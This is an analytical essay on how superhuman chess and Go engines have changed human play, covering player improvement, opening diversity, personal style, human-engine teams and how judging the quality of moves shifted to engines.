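The study found no improvement among the top twenty players after self-taught engines arrived in the late 2010s. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier analysis of 2.8 million moves, had reported gains in both the late 1990s and the late 2010s, but the later gain did not appear in the larger dataset. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and said it had made him a very different player. He went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below its peak in 2012 and 2013.

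Go professionals improved sharply once they had the same kind of engine. Bilalić and colleagues think they improved more than chess players partly because the new engines were a smaller advance in chess. Chess players already had engines much stronger than any human, and the new ones were fewer than 30 Elo points stronger. In Go, the best public programs went from far below professional strength to far above it.

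### Practising against a computer

Professionals now use engines largely to find good moves. Early chess computers were too weak to give strong players reliable answers, so people mostly used them as opponents. Any improvement from playing against them is therefore less likely to have come from copying their moves.

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied about 20,000 tournament players and 500,000 games from 1970 to 2000. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977, and ten years later more than a million West Germans had access to one. A Western trade embargo made it almost impossible for Soviet players to get one until about 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead of Soviet players between those dates and lost their advantage afterwards. The researchers estimated

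effect = change among Western players − change among Soviet players

while adjusting for age and for each player's usual level. Subtracting the Soviet change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as general advances in chess knowledge.

Access to computers raised Western players' ratings by about 11 Elo points, which increases a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.5 to about 0.516 a game. This effect is small, but the estimate is an average over all Western players, including those who never used a computer, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Western players and the players they were compared with had developed in parallel before 1977, and the gap between them closed after 1989.

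The Soviet Union began to open up in the late 1980s, so ratings there could have caught up for many reasons other than computers. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore looked for effects that only computers would have. When early machines played White, they always opened the same way, so people usually took White when they practised against them. Western players' moves did improve more with White than with Black, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

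Comparing players of different strengths gave clearer evidence. The players who benefited were mostly weaker than the best computer on sale that year, and stronger players began to benefit as the machines improved. Political changes would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The pattern also fits the lack of improvement among Go professionals after Crazy Stone came out. Players in countries with few chess events also gained more, presumably because they had fewer people to practise with.

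Players with access to chess computers were less likely than others to turn an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers don't make the careless mistakes that humans do, so people who trained with them had less practice at exploiting those mistakes. They suggest that a training program might work better if it blundered occasionally.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

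Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether experts can learn an engine's ideas and apply them in positions they haven't studied. Their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, involved four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

The researchers first had to find ideas to teach. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented an idea as a list of weights, v, which gives each position a score, v · z, for how strongly the idea is present. When AlphaZero searches, it settles on one continuation and rejects others. The researchers looked for weights that satisfied

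v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, so that the idea was at least as strong in the continuation AlphaZero preferred. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured solutions in which most of the weights were zero, to keep each idea simple.

Many ideas found this way would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers kept an idea only if it met two conditions. Examples of it had to help another AI system learn such positions faster, and it had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. The researchers then collected positions that illustrated each remaining idea and used them as puzzles. In one, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to begin regrouping its pieces on the other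 side of the board.

The grandmasters solved some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. They found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first ones, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

Because the final puzzles used new positions, the grandmasters can't have succeeded by repeating moves they had just seen. They may still have learned something cruder than the intended ideas. After several puzzles where the obvious attack was wrong, a grandmaster could do better on the next just by distrusting obvious attacks. To rule this out, the researchers would need a second group of grandmasters who studied equally surprising solutions based on unrelated ideas.

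Four people are also too few to rule out luck. If each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. The experiment makes it plausible that even the best players can learn new ideas from an engine, but it can't show how many would. It also can't show whether they would win more games, because people solving a puzzle know there is something to find, and nobody tells them that during a game.

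### Shuffled starting positions

Players can also change the rules so that memorised openings are no use. In Fischer random chess, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order that is the same for both sides. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the knights. The king and rooks fill the last three squares in the only order allowed, which makes

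16 × 6 × 10 = 960

starting positions. The game is therefore also called Chess960, and more recently freestyle chess. Organisers draw the position shortly before play begins, and nobody can memorise deep preparation for all 960. Players can still use general ideas they have learned from engines.

Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura, who won the official Fischer random world championships in 2019 and 2022, were already among the best in the world at ordinary chess, so elite strength evidently doesn't depend mainly on memorized openings. Researchers could estimate how much memory contributes by comparing the same players' accuracy over the first 20 moves of ordinary and Fischer random games at the same time limits. Some of the difference would come from the shuffled positions being harder or stranger, so the comparison would give only an upper limit.

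By 2026, Fischer random had an established place in elite chess. According to ChessBase's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026), the 2027 world championship, run with the international chess federation FIDE, will have an open and a women's section, each with eight places, some filled through online qualifiers. Lower-level events can be modest. Lichess' *Chess960 Titled Arena September '26* (2026), an online tournament for players with official titles, had 94 entrants and $1,000 in prizes.

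Most top-level chess still begins from the ordinary starting position. FIDE's new Total Chess World Championship combines three time limits (ChessBase, *Who will become the FIDE World Combined Champion?*, 2026), and its top two finishers qualify for the tournament that selects the challenger for the classical world title. Shorter games give players less time to think after their preparation ends, but players can still prepare their openings.

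## Originality and diversity of play

Most Go professionals now study with the same few engines, which could make them play more alike. Researchers have found that their play in the corners became much more uniform after 2017. But their games also began to depart from all earlier games sooner than before, which may suggest more originality. These findings are compatible because the first is about corner play and the second is about the whole game.

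A move or sequence is novel if it does not appear in earlier recorded games. Diversity is how many different options a community uses and how evenly it uses them. Personal style is what makes one player's choices consistently and recognisably different from another's. A famous example from the late twentieth century is Takemiya Masaki's "Cosmic" style, known for its loose, non-defensive frameworks.

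Suppose a community plays ten games a year. In the first year, it uses five well-known openings, A to E, in two games each. Then somebody finds a new opening, N, and in the second year players use N in seven games and A, B and C in one game each. Novelty has risen, because seven of the ten games contain an opening that nobody had played a year earlier, but diversity has fallen, because most games now use the same opening.

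High diversity doesn't prove that players have styles of their own. In the first year, five players might each have stuck to a favourite opening, or all five might have switched between openings at random. Diversity would be the same either way, but spectators could recognise the players by their openings only if each had a favourite. Very low diversity, as in the second year, limits how much style players can show at that stage of the game.

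### How soon a game becomes unprecedented

Shin and colleagues measured novelty in the same games whose moves they had scored for quality. In each game they looked for the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their database. They then calculated

Novelty Index = 60 − number of the first unprecedented move

with 60 being the last move they examined. A game that becomes unprecedented at move 9 scores 51, and one that follows earlier games until move 15 scores 45.

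The index tends to fall over time even if players are as inventive as ever, because every year adds games to the database and players have to go further into a game before they reach something new. Scores drifted downwards for decades, as the researchers had expected, then jumped after superhuman engines arrived. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback* puts the share of games with novel strategies at 63 percent in 2015 and 88 percent in 2018. Those percentages must refer to novelties very early in the game, since 99 percent of games are unprecedented by move 21.

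A jump in the index could mean that many players were each trying something different, or that they had all adopted the same new opening. In an old opening that thousands of games have explored, players might follow the record until move 15. The first game with a new opening might leave the record at move 6, and the next few games that copy it might leave at move 8 or 9, because hardly anyone has yet explored what comes after it. All of these games score higher than the old ones, even though most of the players were copying the opening. As games with the new opening accumulate, the index should fall again, but the data end in 2021, which may be too early to show it.

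The new ideas might also have come from engines rather than from the players. Shin and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first kept only the novel moves that differed from the engine's top choice, and the index still jumped. They then added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself to the database and dated them just before superhuman engines arrived, so that a human who repeated one of those sequences would no longer count as original. This hardly changed the trend.

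The second test is a weak check for copying. If the added games also ran to 60 moves, there were about 10,000 of them, roughly a tenth as many as the human games. Whole sequences seldom repeat in Go, so even a professional who had learned every corner sequence from an engine would rarely reproduce one of those games from the first move. The test would therefore count most of what the player had copied as new.

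In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the Go teacher points out that an unprecedented board may consist of four memorised corners. This applies even more directly to novelty than to skill. Players who knew only 20 patterns for each corner could combine them in 20^4, or 160,000, ways. Treating rotated and mirrored boards as identical would reduce that number, but the order in which players fill the corners would increase it. A community could therefore keep producing unprecedented boards for decades after it stopped inventing anything.

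### Whether novel moves were better moves

The title of the 2023 study credits the improvement in human play to "increasing novelty". Its main evidence is a regression, a statistical model that estimates how a move's score on the Decision Quality Index varies with its novelty and its date. In simplified form, the result was

quality = 0.60 × after − 0.61 × novel + 0.52 × (after × novel) + other terms

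"After" is 1 for moves played after superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier moves. "Novel" is 1 for the first unprecedented move of a game and 0 for the other moves. The other terms adjust for the player and for how far the game has progressed.

Before superhuman engines, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards they still scored lower, but only by about 0.09 points. Novel moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

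Novel moves also can't directly account for much of the overall improvement. Each game has only one first unprecedented move, and the study covers up to 60 moves a game. Improving one move in 60 by half a point raises the average by less than 0.01 points, compared with a total rise of about 0.6.

Novelty might have helped indirectly, if a new move led to positions that players handled better. The regression can't detect this effect because it counts only the first unprecedented move in a game as novel, although every later board position is also new. Shin and colleagues leave to future research whether engines increased novelty and whether novelty then improved play.

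The figures do suggest that experimenting became less risky. A professional who departed from recorded play in 1990 was giving up a move that colleagues had tested over many games, usually for a worse one. By 2018 a professional could check an idea with an engine beforehand and discard it if it weakened their position. Players would have thought of some of the new moves that passed this check and taken others from the engine, but game records don't show which.

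### Fewer patterns in the corners

Diversity fell sharply over the same years. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the joseki in 52,507 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and used only the first corner in which the players fought, because the stones in that corner influence play in the others.

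The five most common patterns from before 2017 quickly went out of use. Professionals had rarely played four of the five patterns that were most common afterwards. The most popular pattern rose from almost 0 percent of use to 18.7 percent. The combined share of the four most common patterns had stayed between 8 and 13 percent for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent.

Choi and colleagues also calculated a concentration index that takes in every pattern. It is the sum of the squared shares:

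concentration = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

where p₁ is the share of the first pattern, p₂ the share of the second, and so on. In the community of ten games a year, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 in the first year and 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 in the second. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally used options that would be just as concentrated. The result is 5 for the first year, as it should be, and about 1.9 for the second, although players still used four openings.

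For professional Go, the index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, equivalent to a fall from 200 equally used patterns to 20. Professionals still use many rare patterns, but these barely affect the index because it squares each pattern's share.

One fashionable pattern accounts for a large part of the rise in the index. Its 18.7 percent share contributes 0.187², or about 0.035, by itself. If it peaked in the same year as the index, all the other patterns together contributed about 0.015. Excluding it and recalculating the remaining shares gives the equivalent of about 44 equally used patterns, so diversity would have fallen steeply even without it.

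Joseki are meant to be fair to both players, and the new patterns meet that standard better than the old ones. Choi and colleagues found that win rates moved less during the new sequences. Before 2017, professionals had to judge fairness from experience and could reasonably disagree, whereas an engine ranks all the candidates in a single order.

However, players do not all have to choose the sequence at the top of that order. If many early moves are almost equally good, as the Go teacher argues, professionals could have kept much more variety with little loss in win rate. They may have converged partly because it is safer to know one line deeply than several superficially. Choi and colleagues found that players spent less time on the corner patterns after 2017 and more on later moves, which fits the idea that they had prepared the patterns in advance.

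The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8 percent of use among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent among the bottom tenth, up from 4.02 and 2.48 percent in 2003. Before 2017, concentration was about the same in both groups.

Choi and colleagues attribute the greater convergence among top players to their better understanding of engine moves. An engine's output doesn't include the reasons a sequence is good, so a player needs great skill to follow it up correctly, and the best players have nobody else to learn from. But a player can adopt a popular sequence without understanding it, and top players might have converged more simply because they prepare harder or meet one another more often. In the group's earlier study, the weakest professionals improved slightly more than the strongest even though they converged less, so convergence is a poor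 guide to how much a player has learned.

### Four centuries of first moves

A longer record shows that Go had lost diversity before, without engines. Beheim studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on each player's first move, which can be compared across centuries and shapes much of the rest of the game. Allowing for symmetry, there are 16,902 possible pairs of first moves. Players have used 256 of them, and the eight most common pairs account for 90 percent of games.

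Beheim measured diversity with a formula from information theory:

Shannon diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of each opening and Σ means adding up over all of them. The result is again a number of equally used openings. It gives rare openings more weight than the sum of squares does. For the community of ten games a year, it falls from 5 to about 2.6, rather than to 1.9. Over the whole four centuries of Go, the 256 recorded openings are equivalent to 11.1 equally used ones. Old periods have far fewer surviving games than recent ones, so Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period and averaged the results.

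In Japan, a few openings dominated for hundreds of years. The number of openings grew enormously in the decades before the Second World War, especially in the early 1930s, when young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically new ones. Most of these experiments disappeared after the war. Diversity rose again in the 1970s and 1980s, but around 1985 one opening became very popular and displaced many rarer ones. Diversity reached a low in 1996 and its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

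Superhuman engines therefore can't have caused that decline. Criticism from a respected human player can be enough to make a move disappear. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the most admired players of the century, criticised the eighth move of one opening. The move had been growing more popular and had a respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

Beheim connects the decline with changes in which professionals played each other. He treated players as linked if they had played each other, since strong players usually discuss a game after finishing it, and used an algorithm to divide the network into groups. After the war there were many fairly small groups. International tournaments and the internet later merged them into a few very large ones, and diversity fell from its peak in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now.

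The proposed explanation is that moderate separation gives groups time to develop different openings. Isolated groups can't learn from each other, while members of a tightly connected community all hear of the same good idea at once and drop the alternatives before anyone has explored them. This is plausible, and theoretical models support it. But Go has only one history, in which the number of players, their connections, the size of game databases and the compensation points for White all changed over the same decades, so the correlation can't separate their effects.

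Other sports have become more uniform without any superhuman player to copy. Beheim points to professional basketball, where shooting positions have become less varied, and to batting in baseball. Both changes followed the spread of statistical analysis. Players and coaches may start making similar choices whenever they can measure which ones work best, and engines measure this with unusual precision.

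After AlphaGo, the first two moves became moderately more diverse. Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two years have identical shares and grows as they differ. The divergence spiked in 2018 and later returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The third to fifth moves showed the same pattern. No new family of openings appeared, and Beheim describes the effect of engines as modest and short-lived.

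### Why the results differ

| What the researchers compared | Period | Result after superhuman engines arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence of moves, up to move 60 | 1950–2021 | Games became unprecedented sooner |
| First eight moves in one corner | 2003–2021 | Diversity fell from about 200 equally used patterns to about 20 |
| First two moves on the board | 1600–2024 | Diversity rose moderately; yearly change spiked in 2018 and subsided |

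Much of the disagreement comes from which moves are compared. The first two moves usually place one stone each in different corners, and humans seem to have already found the good options. Engines trained without any human games still chose the same main families of openings, so they had little to correct at this level. They had more to correct in the corner fights that come next. Griffin (2026) recounts in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* that players had for generations considered invading a corner early a bad exchange. If players changed their minds about early invasions, the eight-move corner patterns would be transformed while the first two moves stayed the same.

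Beheim's own results for longer sequences support this. He drew the common continuations of each opening as a tree, seven moves deep. The tree for the most popular opening of the internet years gained many branches in those years, then lost branches after AlphaGo. Players were still choosing among at least as many openings as before, but they continued from the most common one in fewer ways.

The measures also track different things, so low change from year to year doesn't mean that diversity has recovered. If players in the imaginary community used N in seven games out of ten every year from then on, the change between years would drop to zero, but diversity would remain at its reduced level. Beheim found that yearly change returned to normal after 2018, as it would if professionals had settled on the engines' sequences and kept playing them.

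The corner data cover only 2003 to 2021. The diversity of first moves was already low by historical standards in 2003, so the earlier figure of 200 patterns may not represent how varied Go was in, say, 1980. Extending the eight-move counts to 2026 would show whether professional play has since become more varied again, perhaps because opponents now know the popular sequences too well.

All three results could describe the same events. Around 2017 and 2018, professionals dropped many old corner sequences and converged on a few new ones. Since few earlier games contained the new sequences, games diverged from all previous ones after fewer moves. The originality of that period may have come largely from the engines and the players who first adopted each idea, while most professionals' play became less varied.

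### Whether players still have their own style

None of these counts follows individual players closely enough to measure style, so the available evidence comes mostly from observers and the players themselves. Griffin's article, which appears to reproduce a feature from MIT Technology Review, describes the first 50 moves as when professionals used to show their personalities. Lee Sedol played provocative moves that invited chaos, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie was known for agile, imaginative ones. Players now memorise similar openings, and their differences show up in the middle game, which has too many possibilities to memorise. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, is combative but composed, while Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women, excels in chaotic positions.

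This account fits the corner data, but people can easily describe a player's style once they know who is playing. A firmer test would be to remove the names from game records and measure how often a program or an expert could identify the players from their moves. If style has moved to the middle game, it should have become harder since 2017 to identify players from the first 50 moves, but not from later ones.

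The most quoted number about style is how often a player's moves match the engine's. Griffin reports that in a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, Shin Jin-seo, nicknamed "Shintelligence", matched the engine's choice 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent for all the league's players. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* cites the figure right after stating that professionals now replicate engine moves "rather than developing their own style".

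That conclusion doesn't follow from the number. In a game of 240 moves, each player makes 120, so Shin Jin-seo would match the engine about 45 times and an average player about 34 times. The 11 extra matches might come from imitation or from his greater skill at finding good moves. Shin and colleagues found that about 40 percent of all professional moves matched the engine's first choice, and most of the 71 years they studied came before any professional could consult one. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because that study covered only the first 60 moves and may have used different engine settings. Still, humans clearly reached a high match rate without an engine to imitate. Some moves are also so obvious that every competent player would make them.

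Many players told Griffin's source that the first 50 moves are often identical to the engine's suggestions. They more likely follow sequences that the engine rates highly, including its second and third choices, than play its top choice every time. The League's average match rate of 28.5 percent implies about 68 top-choice matches in a 240-move game. If the first 50 moves all matched, players would match the engine on only about 18 of the other 190, or less than 10 percent, which is hard to believe of professionals.

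A match rate also doesn't show which moves match. Two players could both score 37.5 percent while one agrees with the engine mainly in the opening and the other mainly in fights. Each would have differed from the engine on 75 of 120 moves, and those moves could be entirely unlike the other player's. Showing that Shin Jin-seo had lost his own style would require knowing how he played before he had engines and whether his choices have since become harder to tell apart from his rivals'.

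He says his game has changed a lot because he has to follow the engine's directions "to some extent", but he doesn't regard agreeing with the engine as the goal. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes his book on the difference between a "blue spot", the engine's top recommendation on the screen, and a truly brilliant move, which "must surpass even the AI's calculations". A match rate would count such a move as a mismatch, just as it counts a blunder.

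In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. In *Go lives*, Lantz values two stones at roughly 18 or 19 points and notes that the engine FineArt still wins about 90 percent of casual online games against professionals at that handicap. Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two. According to Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he won them after returning to his own style instead of imitating AI. Two wins are too few to establish that his style was the reason, and a player who starts with a lead has reason to play differently from an engine anyway. But he could still distinguish his own style from KataGo's after years of studying the engine for most of his waking hours before a match.

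## Who decides what counts as good play

Counting how often Shin Jin-seo's moves match KataGo's makes sense only if KataGo's choice is the standard for a good move. Before superhuman engines, strong players set that standard and argued about it. Authority over quality, the power to decide what counts as good work in a field, depends on whose judgments people accept, so an engine can be stronger than every human without having it.

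### Weak and strong agents

Anicker's account of chess depends on a distinction between weak and strong agents. A weak agent is anything people naturally describe as having plans and opinions. Someone playing a chess computer in 1985 might have said it "wanted" to attack, but nobody would have called a move good because the computer chose it. A strong agent decides whose contributions count. In art, for example, established artists, critics and collectors decide which works count as art and who is an artist.

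The distinction comes from *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024), which treats agency as a status that people grant rather than a quality a system has in itself. Calling an engine a strong agent therefore doesn't imply that it has a mind.

Anicker divides the change in chess into four phases. In the first, programs are too weak to be very useful. Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and winning every game. The second phase, hybridisation, begins when people who use computers get better results than those who don't. Anicker dates it to the 1980s and 1990s, when players began checking openings and chaotic positions by computer. Kasparov took longer to be convinced, and Wilkenfeld quotes his view that engines of the early 1990s played "ugly and inhuman" chess that was of little use for serious training.

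Anicker calls the period between the champion threshold and the contribution threshold "asymmetric complementarity" and thinks engines and grandmasters shared authority during it. The last phase, AI superiority, begins at the contribution threshold, when human corrections stop helping. People then accept only the machine's evaluation of which moves are good. Humans can still specialise in other parts of the activity, such as telling the story of a game.

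This last phase combines a claim about performance with a claim about authority. The two claims need separate evidence, because experts might defer to a machine they could still correct, or keep trusting each other after a machine has surpassed them. A similar four-step scale by the writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, covers only performance. It runs from "subhuman" through "human" and "superhuman" to "ultrahuman", which also begins at the contribution threshold.

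### Human-machine teams

The evidence on performance comes mostly from people who played with engines rather than against them. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game but makes the final decision. He drew the first match 3–3 against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998.

Freestyle chess allowed any combination of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398, won the first of eight large freestyle tournaments. They ran four engines on three computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600, who also had computers, by 2.5–1.5. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer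 built for chess, failed to reach the quarter-finals.

Some of the grandmasters in the tournament were about 1,000 rating points stronger than the amateurs. By the Elo formula, the amateurs playing without computers would score on average about one point in 300 games against them, so the engines must have supplied nearly all the amateurs' strength. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a good method of working with their machine could beat strong players with a worse method. That may be true, but a four-game final is weak evidence for it.

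Two years later, a machine playing alone nearly reversed the result. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) records that a 32-processor computer came first among 112 entrants in the stage before the final. It then finished sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The engine programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won the tournament.

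In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen lists ways a person could help a chess engine. The person could save time by telling it to play an obvious move at once, steer its search away from pointless lines, or prepare a trap for an opponent's engine. Cowen thought the most durable contribution was to run several engines, notice where they disagreed and make them search those positions more deeply. This worked best when each engine had known faults, such as misjudging positions with blocked pawns, because the person then knew which one to distrust.

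The largest comparison is the computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Regan used Stockfish 4, released in 2013, to grade 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. When he ranked the performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places, compared with about 50 expected if the two groups were even. When he ranked them by average error size instead, freestyle entrants took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

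A team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine playing alone and still lose more through its errors. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.05 pawns on each of the others, while an engine matches on 60 and loses 0.03 on each of the others. The team loses 1.5 pawns in total and the engine 1.2. Stockfish also spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves, far less than the players had, so it could have marked a team's deepest ideas as mistakes. Regan argues that quick analysis can still detect differences in quality over many games. But his results don't clearly show that adding humans made engines stronger, even in the years when most people in the field believed it did.

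### When the human stopped adding strength

When humans stopped being useful to a chess engine depends on how long the players have to think. Cowen, summarising a discussion among specialists, wrote in 2013 that humans had long been useless to an engine in games lasting a minute or less. He wrote that in 90-minute games the best human-machine teams had been stronger than engines alone in about 2008, but he doubted that they still were. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best human-machine team came third.

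People could contribute longest in correspondence chess, where players may spend days on a move and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, a 2014 opening book recommended castling, and the engines of the time did too because it left White a pawn ahead. But Black could block the extra pawn in the ending and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

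By the final that began in 2020, this had become much harder. Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring until an opponent advanced a particular pawn. The next step of his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he tried something else and the game ended in a draw. He won the title with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other against somebody who seems to have forfeited nearly all their games.

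Results from four ICCF World Championship finals show how rare wins have become. The figures for the 24th and 29th finals come from the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. Those for the 32nd come from The Spectator and exclude Edwards's two wins and the other forfeits. For the 33rd, Williamson (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, quotes another forum member's count of the games finished by November 2023.

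| Correspondence final | Games counted | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 24th, begun in 2009 | 136 | 35, including 3 by default |
| 29th, 2015–2018 | 136 | 13 |
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 120 | 1 |
| 33rd, games finished by November 2023 | 55 | 0 |

If good play from both sides leads to a draw, a team slightly stronger than an engine will still draw with it, so the draws don't prove that humans add nothing. They do show that any remaining human contribution hardly ever changes the result. Computing power may now matter more. In another article, Edwards (2023) attributes the Russian team's poor result in the correspondence olympiad mainly to sanctions, which kept its players from getting powerful computers.

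Most of the influence that human players still have may be harmful. In the forum discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (smatovic, towforce and Blass, 2023), one participant blames the few decisive games on people who try unusual openings, give their computers too little time or lose interest. A player who always plays the engine's move will do as well as the engine, so people weaken the human-engine team only when they overrule the engine.

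Some people in chess defended human-machine teams for longer. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, a 2018 article recommending a database of correspondence games, maintains that AlphaZero would have struggled to win even one game against a good team. Cowen had changed his mind by then. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he wrote that it was over for the time being, but that humans might return as arbiters between several engines as strong as AlphaZero. Wins have almost disappeared since then, which suggests that such arbiters would have little to decide.

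The sources together suggest that humans stopped adding strength to chess engines in ordinary tournament games sometime between about 2008 and 2017, and in correspondence chess between the late 2010s and about 2020. For Go, *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes Gwern as allowing at most a year in which humans could have helped the machine, assuming a champion could have caught the kind of misjudgement that cost AlphaGo one game against Lee Sedol.

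### How commentators came to follow the engine

Anicker's evidence about authority comes from commentators who explain chess games to the public. He collected 271 hours of live commentary, or 2.2 million words, from five world championships and six tournaments that select the challenger, all held between 2013 and 2024. He chose videos at random, taking 14 hours from the 2013 event and 24 to 30 from each of the others. He used software to list the words grammatically linked to terms such as "engine", "computer" and "human", then read the important passages in context. He also followed chess forums, interviews and talks for three years.

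Commentators used phrases like "the engine says" 158 times, although engines usually produce numbers and moves rather than sentences. They also described engines as thinking, suggesting, liking and wanting things. Throughout the period, commentators used this language, which treats engines as weak agents. Anicker bases the argument that engines became strong agents on what commentators did when an engine's output conflicted with their own judgment.

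At the 2013 world chess championship, the commentators worked without engines. They said they wanted to give average players "the human perspective", and one advised viewers to switch off their computers to understand what the competitors were going through. Showing the best move would have reduced each game to whether the player found it. But engines were already much stronger than the commentators, so anyone with a laptop could see when the commentators were wrong.

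In 2014, broadcasters compromised by putting an evaluation bar beside the board. The bar shows how strongly an engine favours White or Black, but not which move it recommends. If the bar drops after a move, the commentators know the move was a mistake and have to work out why. Anicker finds that they usually start from the bar and quickly withdraw or soften an opinion it contradicts. He describes the commentator and the bar as a single "hybrid entity", in which the engine supplies the verdict and the human explains it.

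The bar doesn't fit his dates well. It arrived three years before AlphaZero, when humans and engines supposedly still shared authority. Commentators were deferring to engines while correspondence players could still improve on them, probably because a commentator has a minute to assess a position and a correspondence player has days. Authority seems to have passed to engines once they were reliably better than the person speaking, even though some people could still correct them.

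Researchers use accuracy to track whether players have improved, and it has also become an everyday standard for judging games. Anicker reports that the concept was unknown in chess a few years ago. Commentators and chess sites also define errors by the engine's evaluation, calling a move a mistake if it lowers the evaluation slightly and a blunder if it lowers it a lot. A high accuracy score doesn't always mean impressive play, because the good moves in a quiet game can be obvious.

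Commentators can still praise a move that the engine rates poorly, but Anicker finds that they qualify the praise, calling the move good "practically speaking" (24 times) or "from a human point of view" (5 times). He takes this as a sign that humans no longer count as authorities on how good a move really is.

Twenty-nine phrases in 271 hours is about one every nine hours, which is too few to support much alone. The totals also combine all the years, so they can't show whether the phrases became more common after self-taught engines arrived. Players could have distinguished a practical choice from the theoretically best one without an engine to defer to. It would help to count the phrases by year and to have a second reader who doesn't know the dates classify a sample of disagreements between commentators and the bar.

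The study is one sociologist's reading of one game. Commentators also perform for an audience, so they may defer to the bar more than professionals do in private. But amateurs seem to behave the same way. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, a club player recalls that onlookers used to gather after a game to suggest moves. They deferred to the stronger players, but anyone could offer an opinion. At a recent tournament, the club player's opponent entered their game into an engine while they queued for a sandwich.

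### Schools, old games and the master's verdict

Chess players once belonged to rival schools with different principles of good play. Nobody could settle their disagreements, and a school's reputation depended on its arguments and its members' results. Anicker thinks schools have become irrelevant now that every professional studies with the same engines. Players have also stopped contributing much to the gradual accumulation of knowledge about the game, which the German master Siegbert Tarrasch regarded as the scientific side of chess.

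Old games have lost some of their authority too. Anicker cites the grandmaster Vincent Keymer's view that historical games are not accurate enough to matter to professionals today. When Edwards checked his own favourite games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He mentions a 2023 book in which Matthew Sadler and Steve Giddins tested 35 classic games and also found conspicuous mistakes. But games full of mistakes can still teach useful ideas, and Edwards recommends studying every grandmaster game with a particular pawn structure before forming a plan.

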